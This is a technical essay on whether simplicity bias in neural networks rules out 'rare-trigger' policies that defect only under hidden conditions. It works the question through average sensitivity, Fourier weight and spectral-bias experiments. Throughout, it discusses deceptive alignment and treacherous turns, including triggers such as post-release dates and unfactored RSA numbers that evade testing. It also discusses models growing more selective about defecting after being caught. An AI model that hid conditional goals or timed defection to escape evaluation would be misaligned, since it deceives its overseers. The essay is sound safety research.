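# Rare-trigger defection and simplicity bias: what sensitivity, frequency and description length can and cannot rule out

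## Policies that defect only on rare inputs, and the argument from simplicity bias

A trained neural network computes a function from inputs to behavior. AI safety researchers worry about functions that produce good behavior on almost every input and bad behavior when a rare condition holds. A developer could test such a model for months without encountering the condition. Researchers disagree about how likely ordinary training is to produce a model like this. Part of the disagreement concerns *simplicity bias*, the tendency of an architecture and its training to produce functions that are simple by some stated measure. Some writers expect this bias to keep rare switches from good to bad behavior out of trained networks, while others, who mean something different by "simple", expect it to favor deceptive models.

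### A policy with a rare trigger

The problem survives a drastic simplification. Let an input be a string of n bits, and let behavior take only two values, cooperate (+1) and defect (−1). A *policy* f is then a function from n-bit strings to {+1, −1}. The *base policy* g is the policy as it would be without any hidden condition. A *trigger* is a condition on the input under which f departs from g, and the inputs that meet it form the trigger set T:

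f(x) = −g(x) if x is in T, and f(x) = g(x) otherwise.

The *trigger probability* p is the share of inputs, under a stated distribution, that lie in T.

Suppose inputs have n = 100 bits and the base policy always cooperates. The policy f defects exactly when 20 specified bits take specified values, so f cooperates on an input that matches only 19 of them. The remaining 80 bits are free, so T contains 2⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings. If all strings are equally likely, p = 2⁸⁰/2¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻²⁰ = 1/1,048,576, or about one input in a million.

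T contains roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ strings and is hard to hit only because the input space is so much larger. A tester who draws m inputs at random hits the trigger at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, which is about 0.1% for a thousand draws and about 9% for a hundred thousand. The tester needs about 727,000 draws for an even chance of hitting it and a little over 3.1 million for a 95% chance.

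The same arithmetic applies to training data. A random training set of 100,000 inputs has a 91% chance of containing no triggered input. On such a set, f and g agree on every input and so have the same training loss, which means the loss cannot determine which policy training produces.

The probability p depends on the stated distribution, and the figure of one in a million is for random strings. If the 20 bits encoded a date after the model's release, the trigger would be missing from every test before release and present in every input after that date, so p can be tiny in the laboratory and still be 1 in deployment.

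### Deceptive alignment

The best-known reason to care about such policies is *deceptive alignment*. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger (evhub) defines it as the case where a model looks aligned in training because it is actively trying to, for instrumental reasons. The model has some goal of its own and performs well in order to get through training with that goal intact. He distinguishes this from ordinary dishonesty. For example, a language model that has often seen programmers make the same mistake may reproduce the bug without any ulterior motive, even though, in some sense, it knows how to write the function correctly.

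He borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, another AI safety researcher, in which a child inherits a large business and must hire someone to run it. Some candidates want to help the child (saints), some want to please the child (sycophants), and some want control of the business for their own purposes and will act helpful until they have it (schemers). The deceptively aligned model corresponds to the schemer, and a skilled schemer behaves exactly like a saint during the hiring.

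In the terms above, the schemer has a *hidden conditional goal*, a goal that shows in behavior only under a condition that rarely or never occurs in training and testing. The policy f describes the schemer's behavior but not its motive, so a lookup of 20 bits would give the same function as an elaborate plan triggered by the same 20 bits. That is a real loss, but perhaps a tolerable one, because measures of how a function's output varies with its input depend only on the function.

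When a reader asked whether one could simply test the model on different inputs, Hubinger answered that a model can limit its defection to distributions its developers are unable to generate, because recognizing a sample can be much easier than producing one. He cited Paul Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has managed to factor. A model could check by multiplication whether an input contains the factors, but no tester could write such an input. The 20-bit trigger is easier to produce, since anyone who knew the 20 values could write a triggering input at once, and someone who did not know them could still find one by luck.

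Hubinger guesses that a model retrained after someone catches it defecting is more likely to become more selective about when it defects than to lose the disposition. The toy case illustrates how small a change this could require. If the new policy defects only when 20 further named bits also have specified values, which the discovered input does not match, it cooperates on that input, and its trigger probability drops from one in a million to one in about 1.1 trillion.

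Developers do plan for models of this kind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's approach, includes deception and scheming among the forms of misalignment that must be addressed. The second line of defense, which includes monitoring and access control, treats the model as an untrusted insider in case training has failed to align it. If simplicity bias ruled out hidden conditional goals, much of the reason for this second line of defense would disappear.

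### What simplicity bias is, and why it needs a measure

When several functions fit the training data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one a network learns. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) gives the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that agree with all 992 problems has more than 430 million digits, and the share of them that would get even half of the unseen problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet networks do generalize to unseen problems, so training must be very different from drawing at random from the functions that fit.

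Ordinary training avoids the bad functions even though networks can represent them. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the training objective that rewards a network for failing on a validation set. The resulting networks fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on held-out data. Many of them are close in weight space to the networks that ordinary training finds.

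Simplicity bias is a common explanation for why networks generalize. The architecture and the training procedure favor simple functions, and the functions that generalize are mostly simple. The training data also matters. In his talk, Hubinger gives the example of a classifier trained on blue shapes of one form and red shapes of another, which classifies by color when the colors are swapped. Alex Turner, also a safety researcher, objected in the comments that such preferences come more from the data than from the architecture. He argued that image networks rely on texture because training crops the pictures so tightly that shapes rarely survive, and that the networks learn shape when the crops are looser. Hubinger replied that data and bias are both essential, and that fixing only one of them allows essentially any result.

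But whether a policy is simple depends on how simplicity is measured, and reasonable measures can disagree badly. For example, a policy on 100-bit inputs that cooperates when the number of 1s is even can be specified in one line of code, yet changing any single bit flips its output. For a policy that cooperates everywhere except on 100,000 arbitrary strings, writing out the exceptions takes ten million bits, yet changing bits at random would almost never change the output. The even-number rule is far simpler by *description length*, the number of bits needed to specify a function in a fixed language, while the policy with the long list of exceptions is far simpler by any measure of how often the output changes.

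Researchers have reported simplicity bias in more than one of these senses. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* summarizes work, partly on images of handwritten digits, in which simple means low Kolmogorov complexity. Kolmogorov complexity, the ideal form of description length, is the length of the shortest program that computes a function. No procedure can compute it in general, so any experiment on it is indirect, and the summary describes the conclusions as highly suggestive but not definitive. Other work describes the bias in terms of frequency, meaning how rapidly the output varies across inputs. Critics of the deceptive-alignment worry use this second sense.

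### Who claims what

Most of Belrose and Pope's post responds to the counting argument. As they present it, many goals would lead a model to scheme while few would make it genuinely well behaved, so training will probably produce a schemer. They reply that the same reasoning would predict that networks always memorize and never generalize, which is false. Their argument from simplicity bias takes up two sentences near the end, in a short list of reasons for thinking that the known biases of training count against scheming. They write that networks favor low-frequency functions, "functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change", whereas scheming requires a model to change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle cues that it is outside a sandbox and could escape. They call this change a *treacherous turn*, the usual name for the moment when a model that has behaved well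 starts to act on its real aims.

Other writers have since compressed this into the claim that a treacherous turn is a high-frequency behavior. That wording isn't in the post, but the argument depends on something like it. In the comments, Belrose called the literature on frequency bias quite rigorous. She described it as a bias in the distribution of functions that a network's random initial weights produce before training. Under weak assumptions, she wrote, that distribution favors lower frequencies, and she took this as evidence against scheming. The post's overall estimate of the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

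Hubinger reaches the opposite conclusion using a different measure of simplicity, the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that a model's weights implement. He argues that the simplest model that does well on a sufficiently complex training objective is deceptive, because it needs only a very short goal of its own and can work out the rest. He thinks a bias toward algorithms that need little computation would make deception less likely, since the deceptive model has extra reasoning to do, but he doubts that such a bias is compatible with good generalization. He also gave some off-the-cuff estimates, which he asked readers not to take too seriously, including about 90% that deceptive alignment eventually appears if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments without limit.

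The 90% and the 0.1% are estimates of different events, since Hubinger's is conditional on scaling that never stops. The gap is still enormous, even though both sides believe in simplicity bias. In the comments on the 2024 post, Belrose objected that deep learning adjusts the parameters of a circuit of fixed size and does not search over programs of varying length, so she considered arguments from program length irrelevant. Hubinger answered that his formalism is easy to restrict to algorithms of fixed size, but neither persuaded the other.

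### Two questions in one

The dispute mixes two questions. The first is whether a given measure of complexity rates f, which has the rare trigger, as much more complex than g. This is a mathematical question, and we can answer it exactly for the 100-bit example. The second is whether training would produce f. To answer that, we need to know which measure the bias of actual networks follows, how strong that bias is, and what the training data reward.

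If the training data contain triggered inputs and reward defection on them, a policy that ignores the trigger has higher training loss, which may outweigh the simplicity bias even when the trigger adds a lot of complexity. If no triggered input appears in training, the always-cooperate policy fits the data as well as f and is at least as simple by every measure mentioned so far, so there is no evident reason for training to add a trigger, even one that adds little complexity.

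Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming supplied the counting argument, argued in a reply under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the fact that networks generalize is not enough to conclude that they will not scheme. One also has to name a property that training prefers and show that schemers lack it. If the property is behaving similarly on training data and new data, Carlsmith asked in what sense a schemer lacks it, since a schemer pursues the same goal in both places. If the property is simplicity, he wrote, the worry is that schemers have it. He granted in passing that fitting the training data and then switching to a very different function elsewhere seems intuitively not simple, which is close to the intuition behind the frequency argument.

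The frequency argument therefore requires showing that networks are biased against high-frequency functions and that a rare trigger makes a function high-frequency in that same sense. Belrose and Pope allude to evidence for the first claim and largely assume the second. Hubinger likewise has to show that training keeps description length low and that some deceptive model has a short description.

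His comparison also differs from the one in the 100-bit example, where the base policy is a constant, about as simple as a function can be, so any complexity in f comes from the trigger. In the models Hubinger has in mind, the well-behaved alternative also needs a long description, because it has to fully specify what its developers want. A deceptive model that shortens that specification could include a trigger and still have a shorter description overall.

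## What average sensitivity records of a rare trigger

Average sensitivity is a standard measure of how much a function's output changes as its input changes. For a function on bit strings, it is the average number of bits in a random input that would each change the output if flipped alone. In the 100-bit example, the trigger raises it from 0 to about 0.00004. A large increase would have supplied much of the argument for the step that Belrose and Pope largely assume.

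### Sensitivity and its average

The *sensitivity* of a policy at an input is the number of single-bit changes to that input that change the output. *Average sensitivity* is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ n-bit inputs, each counted equally. The influence of a bit is the probability that flipping it changes the output at a uniformly random input. Average sensitivity equals the sum of the influences of all n bits, so it is also called total influence (O'Donnell, 2021).

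To do the counting, treat the inputs as the corners of an n-dimensional cube and draw an edge between any two that differ in exactly one bit. A *boundary edge* is one whose two ends get different outputs. Each boundary edge adds 1 to the sensitivity at both of its ends, so

average sensitivity = 2 × (number of boundary edges) / 2ⁿ.

A constant policy has no boundary edges, so it scores 0. A policy that copies one bit of its input scores 1, because flipping that bit always changes the output and flipping any other bit never does. Parity, the even-number rule from earlier, scores n, the maximum. A function picked at random from all functions on n bits typically scores about n/2.

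Majority, which cooperates when more than half of the bits are 1, has an average sensitivity of about √(2n/π), or 8 for n = 100. Sensitivity is distributed very unevenly across strings, and *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) gives exact counts. At 100 bits, a string with exactly 50 ones has sensitivity 50, a string with 51 ones has sensitivity 51, and every other string has sensitivity 0. The sensitive strings are about 16% of the total.

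Research on transformers uses the same definition. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, average sensitivity over uniformly distributed bit strings. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, do the same and then divide by n, so that parity scores 1 at every length.

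### The value for the 20-bit trigger

In the 100-bit example, the base policy always cooperates, and f defects on the 2⁸⁰ strings whose 20 trigger bits all have the specified values. Flipping any trigger bit in one of these strings restores cooperation, while flipping any of the other 80 bits gives another triggered string. Each triggered string therefore has exactly 20 boundary edges, for a total of 20 × 2⁸⁰. The average sensitivity is 2 × 20 × 2⁸⁰ / 2¹⁰⁰ = 40/2²⁰, or about 0.00004.

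With k trigger bits, the same count gives an average sensitivity of k × 2¹⁻ᵏ, however many other bits the input has. This is the textbook value for the AND function on k bits, and Bun (2022) describes it as exponentially small in *Influence and Stability*.

The formula's value shrinks quickly as k grows, so more selective triggers have lower average sensitivity. The retrained policy that requires 20 further bits to match has k = 40 and an average sensitivity of about 7 × 10⁻¹¹. A preference for low average sensitivity would therefore very slightly encourage the shift toward more selective triggers that Hubinger expects from retraining.

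The 0.00004 is again an average over inputs with very different sensitivities. Sensitivity is 20 at each triggered string, 1 at each string that matches exactly 19 of the 20 trigger bits, and 0 everywhere else. Only about one input in 50,000 has nonzero sensitivity, so a random sample can easily miss all of them. For strings longer than ten bits, Bhattamishra and colleagues estimate average sensitivity from 10,000 sampled strings. On f, this procedure would return exactly 0 about 82% of the time, which is the value it would also return for a policy that always cooperates.

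### A bound for every rare trigger

The conclusion also holds for real triggers, which need not be lists of specified bits, and for real base policies, which are not constant. If f and g differ only on a set T containing a share p of all strings, their average sensitivities differ by at most 2np.

Whether an edge is a boundary edge depends only on the outputs at its two ends. Since f and g agree outside T, only edges that touch T can be boundary edges for one policy and not the other. T contains p × 2ⁿ strings and each lies on n edges, so at most np × 2ⁿ edges touch T. Each edge that changes status changes the average sensitivity by 2/2ⁿ, so the average sensitivities of f and g differ by at most 2np.

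For n = 100 and p = 2⁻²⁰ the bound is about 0.0002. It holds whatever the shape of T and whatever f does there. It also holds for more than two outputs, so it covers a policy that does something elaborate and different on every triggered input. At n = 100, a trigger would have to hold on at least one string in 200 to add as much average sensitivity as a rule that copies one bit has.

The increase equals the bound, 2np, if the base policy is constant and no two triggered strings are neighbors, because every edge that touches T is then a boundary edge. The 20-bit trigger produces a fifth of that increase, because only 20 of the 100 edges at each triggered string lead out of T.

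A trigger can also lower average sensitivity. Suppose the base policy is parity, so every edge is a boundary edge. If its output is reversed on the 20-bit trigger set, the two ends of each of the 20 × 2⁸⁰ edges leading out of the set have the same output. This lowers average sensitivity from 100 by about 0.00004, so the policy with the hidden trigger is simpler than parity by this measure.

Whether such small differences matter depends on how strongly training prefers low average sensitivity. If, other things equal, the chance of learning a policy halved with each extra unit of average sensitivity, training would favor the always-cooperate policy over f by a factor of only 1.00003. For training to favor it two to one, the chance would have to halve with each extra 0.00004 units, and training would then favor a constant policy over one that copies a single bit by 2²⁶²¹⁴ to 1. The arithmetic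 doesn't rule out such a strong preference, but anyone who relies on average sensitivity to exclude rare triggers needs evidence that training has one.

### Small sets have large boundaries

There is also a lower bound. If a policy defects on a share p of all strings and cooperates on the rest, its average sensitivity is at least 2p log₂(1/p). This is the *edge-isoperimetric inequality*, which limits how small the boundary of a set of a given size can be.

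A rare trigger is sensitive for its size, in the sense that on average at least log₂(1/p) of the n edges at a triggered string lead out of the trigger set. This minimum grows as the set gets smaller. A set with p = 2⁻²⁰ must average at least 20 edges out of the set per string, however the strings are arranged.

The proof goes by induction on the number of bits. Pick one bit and split the cube into two halves according to its value. Let a and b be the shares of the two halves that lie in the trigger set, with a ≥ b, so that p = (a + b)/2. Flipping the chosen bit changes the output on at least a share a − b of inputs. The other bits contribute the average of the two halves' own average sensitivities, which by the induction hypothesis is at least a log₂(1/a) + b log₂(1/b). It remains to show that

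(a − b) + a log₂(1/a) + b log₂(1/b) ≥ (a + b) log₂(2/(a + b)),

where the right side is just 2p log₂(1/p). The two sides are equal when a = b. If a then increases while b stays fixed, the slope of the left side exceeds that of the right by log₂((a + b)/a), which is never negative, so the inequality continues to hold.

The 20-bit trigger meets the minimum exactly, since 2 × 2⁻²⁰ × 20 is the 40/2²⁰ found above. Ellis, Keller and Lifshitz (2017) state in *On a biased edge isoperimetric inequality for the discrete cube* that equality holds only for subcubes, the sets obtained by fixing some bits and leaving the others free. They also cite an earlier proof by Ellis that a set whose boundary is close to the minimum must be close to a subcube. So when the base policy is constant, a trigger defined by a list of required bit values has the lowest average sensitivity possible for its size. With n =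 100 and p = 2⁻²⁰, every trigger on a constant base has an average sensitivity between about 0.00004 and 0.0002.

### Dividing by the variance

A defender of the frequency argument could reply that average sensitivity should be judged relative to how much f varies, not by its absolute size. The output of f is almost always the same, so most flips were bound to leave it unchanged. The natural adjustment is to divide average sensitivity by the variance of the output, which is 4p(1 − p) for a policy that defects on a share p of inputs.

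For k trigger bits the result is almost exactly k/2, so f scores 10. Majority has a variance close to 1, so it stays at about 8. On this scale a rare trigger is more complex than majority, and adding trigger bits makes it more complex.

| Policy on 100 bits | Average sensitivity | Divided by variance |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | undefined (0/0) |
| Defect on a 40-bit trigger | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 20 |
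| Defect on the 20-bit trigger | 0.00004 | 10 |
| Defect on scattered strings, same p | 0.0002 | 50 |
| Copy one bit | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 8 | 8 |
| Typical random function | 50 | 50 |
| Parity | 100 | 100 |

The "scattered strings" in the table are a trigger set in which no two strings are neighbors.

The normalized score compares the probability that an input and a random neighbor get different outputs with the probability that two independently drawn inputs do. The first is average sensitivity divided by n, and the second is half the variance. For f, the first is a fifth of the second. For the scattered trigger, the two are almost equal, so an input's neighbors give almost no information about whether it is triggered.

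This is a reasonable sense in which a rare trigger is complex, but f scores 10 only because its base policy is constant. Suppose instead that the base policy g copies some bit outside the trigger, and f reverses that bit on the trigger set. Then g has average sensitivity 1 and f has 1.00004. Both have variance 1, so normalizing doesn't move them any further apart.

To recover the score of 10, we have to apply the normalization to the difference between the policies. Let h(x) = f(x)g(x), which is +1 where the policies agree and −1 where they differ. This h is the original 20-bit trigger on a constant background, and it scores 10 whatever g is. But computing h requires g, which a developer who has only the trained network doesn't have. The function f alone doesn't determine which part of its behavior is the base policy and which is the exception.

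The same problem limits what a simplicity bias could do. If training favored policies with low normalized sensitivity, the preference would apply to f as a whole. Any useful model's base policy already varies a lot, so adding a rare trigger would barely change the normalized sensitivity of f.

### Which inputs the average covers

All of these figures treat every bit string as equally likely, but real inputs are not. Under another distribution, average sensitivity is the expected number of single-bit flips that change the output when the input is drawn from that distribution. Ellis and colleagues study the case where each bit is independently 1 with some fixed probability q. If the 20-bit trigger requires all 20 bits to be 1, flipping any one of them changes the output exactly when the other 19 are 1, so the average sensitivity is 20q¹⁹. This is 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ when q = 0.1 and 2.7 when q = 0.9.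 At q = 0.9, however, the trigger holds on about 12% of inputs, so it is no longer rare.

The bound of 2np changes too, because the two ends of an edge may now have different probabilities. The same argument gives np + r, where p is the trigger probability under the new distribution and r is the expected number of single-bit changes that would move a randomly drawn input from outside T into T. Under the uniform distribution, r is at most np, so the bound of 2np still holds. Under other distributions, r can be large even when p is 0.

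If the date trigger's 20 specified values encode a month after the model's release, and every date in the training data differs from that month in at least two bits, then p and r are both 0. The average sensitivity of f over training inputs is then exactly 0, the same as for always cooperating. During the trigger month, every input carries the specified date and flipping any of the 20 bits would restore cooperation, so the average sensitivity is 20, which is higher than majority's. On random strings, the same policy has an average sensitivity of 0.00004.

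Now suppose a single bit replaces the date and records whether the model has been released. This bit is always 0 in training, so again no training input is triggered. But flipping the bit would trigger any of them, so r = 1 and the average sensitivity over training inputs is 1.

In the second case, one change can switch the condition on from any input. Such a condition can't be rare among bit strings. Every string outside T must have a neighbor in T, and each string in T has only n neighbors, so T contains at least 1/(n + 1) of all strings, or 1/101 here. The 2np bound depends on the trigger's share of all strings, even if the trigger never occurs in real data. For a share of 1/101, the bound is nearly 2.

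Sensitivity is harder to define for text, because language models read tokens (words or pieces of words) and each position can hold many different ones. Suppose an input has 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the policy defects whenever one particular token appears anywhere. If a position counts as sensitive when *some* replacement there changes the output, almost every input has a sensitivity of 100, the same as parity on 100 bits. If the replacement is instead a token drawn at random, the output changes at about 0.004 positions on average.

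*Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) adapts sensitivity to text by defining it for an arbitrary distribution over word sequences and accounting for how context limits the possible replacements. On a definition of this kind, a trigger word that fits almost no context would add little to average sensitivity, and a date that never varies within the data would add nothing, because there is no other date to substitute. The date-triggered policy would then score 0 both in training, when it always cooperates, and during the trigger month, when it always defects.

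## High-frequency weight, spectral bias and rare triggers

Belrose and Pope's argument is about frequency, which average sensitivity measures only indirectly. Fourier analysis splits a policy into weighted components of different frequencies, so we can compute how much high-frequency weight a rare trigger adds. About 98% of the weight added by the 20-bit trigger is high-frequency, but the added weight is only about four millionths of the policy's total.

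### Policies as sums of parities

On bit strings, parities take the place of sine waves. For a set S of bit positions, let χ_S(x) be +1 if x has an even number of 1s in those positions and −1 if it has an odd number. The number of positions in S is the *degree* of the parity. It corresponds to frequency, because a parity of high degree changes sign when any one of many bits flips. *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) uses the same correspondence to define smoothness for binary data.

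Every function f on n-bit strings is a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x), with f̂(S) = E[f(x) χ_S(x)].

The sum runs over all 2ⁿ sets S, and E is the average over all strings. The product of two different parities is itself a parity, on the positions that belong to exactly one of the two sets, and it equals +1 as often as −1. So when we square the sum and average, the cross terms vanish and only the squares remain:

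E[f²] = Σ f̂(S)².

This is *Parseval's identity*. A policy takes only the values +1 and −1, so its squared coefficients add up to 1. The squared coefficient of a parity is its *Fourier weight*. The weight of the empty set, whose parity is always +1, is the square of the policy's average output. The other weights add up to the variance of the output.

Average sensitivity can be read off the weights. Flipping bit i reverses the sign of χ_S if S contains i and does nothing otherwise. The difference between f(x) and the output after the flip is therefore 2 Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x), summed over the sets that contain i. This difference is ±2 where the flip changes the output and 0 elsewhere, so its mean square is four times the influence of bit i. By Parseval it is also four times the weight on sets that contain i. Adding up over all bits counts each set once for every position in it, which gives

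average sensitivity = Σ |S| f̂(S)².

*Quantum speedups need structure* (2019) lists this formula among the basic facts. The formula also explains the normalized scores in the previous section. Average sensitivity divided by variance is the average degree of the non-constant weight, so the 20-bit trigger's score of 10 means that its non-constant weight has an average degree of 10.

The formula also limits a policy's weight above degree k to at most its average sensitivity divided by k, because each unit of that weight adds more than k to average sensitivity. *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) proves a concentration result for monotone functions under a similar limit on influence.

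### The spectrum of the 20-bit trigger

For a trigger bit i, the expression (1 ± χ_i)/2, with the right choice of sign, equals 1 if the bit has its specified value and 0 otherwise. The product of 20 such factors is 1 on triggered strings and 0 on all others. Multiplying it out gives every parity on a subset of the trigger bits exactly once, each with coefficient ±2⁻²⁰. Since f is 1 minus twice this product,

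- f̂(S) = ±2⁻¹⁹ if S is a non-empty set of trigger bits,
- f̂(S) = 1 − 2⁻¹⁹ if S is empty,
- f̂(S) = 0 if S contains any of the other 80 bits.

All the non-constant coefficients have the same size, but there are only 20 parities of degree 1, compared with 15,504 of degree 5 and 184,756 of degree 10. The weight is therefore distributed over degrees like the number of heads in 20 fair coin tosses, with about 98% of it above degree 5.

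There are 2²⁰ − 1 of these coefficients, each with weight 2⁻³⁸, so their total weight is almost exactly 2⁻¹⁸, or 4p (about 0.000004). The constant term has the other 99.9996% of the policy's weight.

| Policy on 100 bits | Weight at degree 0 | Degrees 1 to 5 | Above degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect on the 20-bit trigger | 0.999996 | 0.00000008 | 0.0000037 |
| Copy one bit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
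| Majority | 0.006 | 0.790 | 0.204 |
| Parity | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Majority has more than 50,000 times as much weight above degree 5 as f does, although the trigger's weight has the higher average degree.

Discarding every component above degree 5 would remove the trigger. The remaining sum is about 0.96 on triggered strings, so rounding it to the nearer output gives cooperation everywhere. More generally, two different policies with no components above degree k must disagree on at least a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all strings. This is because their difference is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most k, which must be non-zero on at least that fraction of the cube. A strict cap at degree 19 would therefore exclude every trigger with p = 2⁻²⁰, whatever the base policy.

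The frequency argument depends on this kind of result, but the result requires a cap that forbids high-degree components of any size. A penalty that grows with the amount of high-degree weight would apply here to a weight of only about 0.000004.

### A bound for any trigger and any degree

The same conclusion holds for other triggers and other base policies. The full policy is f = g + d, where g is the base policy and d is the change the trigger makes. The value of d is −2g, which is ±2, on the trigger set and 0 elsewhere. So E[d²] = 4p, and the norm of d, the square root of this average, is 2√p.

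Now remove all components of degree k or less from f, g and d. Parseval's identity implies that removing components never increases a norm, so what remains of d still has norm at most 2√p. Writing f_{>k} for the part of f above degree k, the triangle inequality gives

‖f_{>k}‖ ≤ ‖g_{>k}‖ + 2√p.

For p = 2⁻²⁰ the last term is 1/512. The effect on weight depends on the base policy g, because norms are square roots of weights. If g has weight W above degree k, squaring the inequality shows that the trigger adds at most 4√(pW) + 4p to that weight. This bound is less than 0.004 for p = 2⁻²⁰, and it reduces to 4p when g is constant.

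The proof uses only that the components are orthogonal, so it also applies to sine waves, or to any other orthogonal notion of frequency, provided that p is the trigger probability under the distribution that defines the averages.

Nor is the high average degree peculiar to triggers defined by a list of bits. The *level inequalities* say that every small set has little of its weight at low degrees. If T contains a share p of all strings and k is at most 2 ln(1/p), then the function that is 1 on T and 0 elsewhere has weight at most

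(2e ln(1/p) / k)ᵏ p²

at degrees 0 to k. Its total weight is p, so for a fixed k the low-degree fraction goes to zero as the set gets rarer. With p = 2⁻²⁰, no set of any shape can have more than about 1.5% of its weight at degree 3 or below. At degree 5 the inequality is loose, allowing up to 74% where the 20-bit trigger has only 2%.

The proof damps the function by multiplying each coefficient by ρ to the power of its degree, for some ρ between 0 and 1. The hypercontractive inequality, another standard fact in *Quantum speedups need structure*, bounds the total weight of the damped function by p^(2/(1+ρ²)), which is at most p^(2−2ρ²). The damped function keeps at least a fraction ρ²ᵏ of the original weight at degrees up to k. Dividing the bound by ρ²ᵏ and choosing ρ² = k/(2 ln(1/p)) gives the formula.

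### A narrow bump

In the continuous case, let the input be a number between 0 and 1, and let the policy cooperate everywhere except on an interval of width w. Expanding the policy in waves of whole-number frequency j gives coefficients of size 2|sin(πjw)|/(πj), which is close to 2w for every j well below 1/w. The change from always cooperating therefore has a spectrum about 1/w wide, but its mean square is only 4w.

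If w is one millionth, the coefficients are about two millionths each, at frequencies extending into the hundreds of thousands. The 20-bit trigger has nearly the same numbers, with coefficients of size 2p and total weight close to 4p. Narrowing the bump shifts its spectrum to higher frequencies and reduces its energy.

A policy with a narrow bump changes its output twice, once at each end of the bump. A function that oscillates rapidly across the whole interval changes its output almost everywhere, and all of its energy is at high frequencies. People who call a sudden switch "high-frequency" may be thinking of the oscillating function.

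### What the spectral-bias experiments found

*Spectral bias* is the finding that networks fit the low-frequency parts of a target before the high-frequency parts. The best-known experiments used networks that are tiny by present standards. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network with 256 units per layer on 200 evenly spaced points to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the highest frequency had ten times the amplitude of the lowest.

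They then added small random changes to the weights of a trained network. The high-frequency parts of its output deteriorated much faster than the low-frequency parts, so they concluded that the parameter settings that express high frequencies occupy a small volume. For images of handwritten digits, where computing a full spectrum is impractical, they added waves of different frequencies to the labels. Low-frequency noise hurt the network's best validation score, while high-frequency noise barely affected it, because the network fitted the true labels before it fitted the noise.

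These results concern the order in which networks learn frequencies, and do not show a cap on the frequencies they can represent. The same paper proves that the spectrum of a ReLU network, whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, falls off as a power of frequency. In most directions of a d-dimensional input space it falls as the inverse (d + 1)th power, but in some special directions it can fall as slowly as the inverse square. Such networks can therefore represent narrow bumps, at least approximately.

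The sine waves in the experiment also had amplitudes between 0.1 and 1, and each appeared throughout the data. But each component of the 20-bit trigger has a coefficient of about 0.000002, and a typical training set of 100,000 random strings contains no example of the change. Slow learning of the sine waves is therefore weak evidence about how a network would learn the trigger's components, which are much smaller and may be absent from the data.

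Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, also added waves to the training labels, but tested larger image classifiers. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fitted low-frequency waves almost immediately but had not fitted sufficiently high-frequency ones after 250 epochs. Larger models fitted a given high frequency more readily.

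Their other method gradually blends one photograph into another and tracks how the classifier's output changes. During training, the output became smoother between photographs of the same class and less smooth between photographs of different classes. This difference was larger in more accurate models. A good classifier has to change its answer somewhere between a cat and a dog, and better classifiers seem to change it more sharply.

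The method averages over many paths, so it would detect rare triggers poorly. On CIFAR-10, the team used 2,000 paths within classes and 9,000 between classes, typically with 50 to 100 images on each. Even if every blended image were an independent draw, a one-in-a-million trigger would appear about once in total.

The bias also depends on the network's activation function. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, analyzed a simplified one-dimensional network in which only the output weights change. With n ReLU units, the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning rates grows like n⁴. With "Hat" units, whose activation rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, the ratio stays bounded. In their experiment with 8,000 hidden units and a target made of three sine waves, the ReLU network learned the low frequencies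 first, but the Hat network did not.

A review by Xu, Zhang and Cai (2025), *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*, reports the same order of learning, low frequencies before high ones, across common network structures, loss functions and optimizers, including quasi-Newton methods. The review derives a reason for this order in a network with one hidden layer of tanh units. An error at frequency k contributes a gradient to the parameters of a unit with input weight w, and that gradient shrinks roughly as exp(−π|k|/(2|w|)). At w = 0.5, each extra unit of frequency reduces it about 23-fold.

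Most of the review describes ways to overcome spectral bias in networks that solve differential equations. One is to add the derivative of the output to the loss, which gives high frequencies more weight. The quantitative theory that Xu and colleagues present applies to very wide two-layer networks, whose training is close to linear. The learning order is well supported, but it depends on the activation function and the loss. These studies also used curves, images and differential equations rather than language models.

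Whether the bias explains why networks generalize is less settled, and Belis and colleagues still called this explanation a hypothesis in April 2026. They favor smooth models for a reason that resembles the frequency argument. The raw distribution of a finite training set is non-zero on only a few strings, so it has a dense spectrum with large high-order coefficients. They treat these coefficients as artifacts of limited data and propose to filter them out. But the distribution they filter consists entirely of narrow spikes, whereas f is constant except for one small exception.

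### Is a treacherous turn high-frequency?

AISafety.info's introductory article *What are inductive biases* gives a short version of the argument, in which a treacherous turn counts as high-frequency because it involves "a phase shift in behavior from the training distribution to the test distribution". One person discussing the article found this too vague to be persuasive, because it was unclear how to build high-level concepts out of low-frequency parts or how to tell whether the result is low-frequency. The same person thought claims that utility maximization has a short description length were about as hand-wavy.

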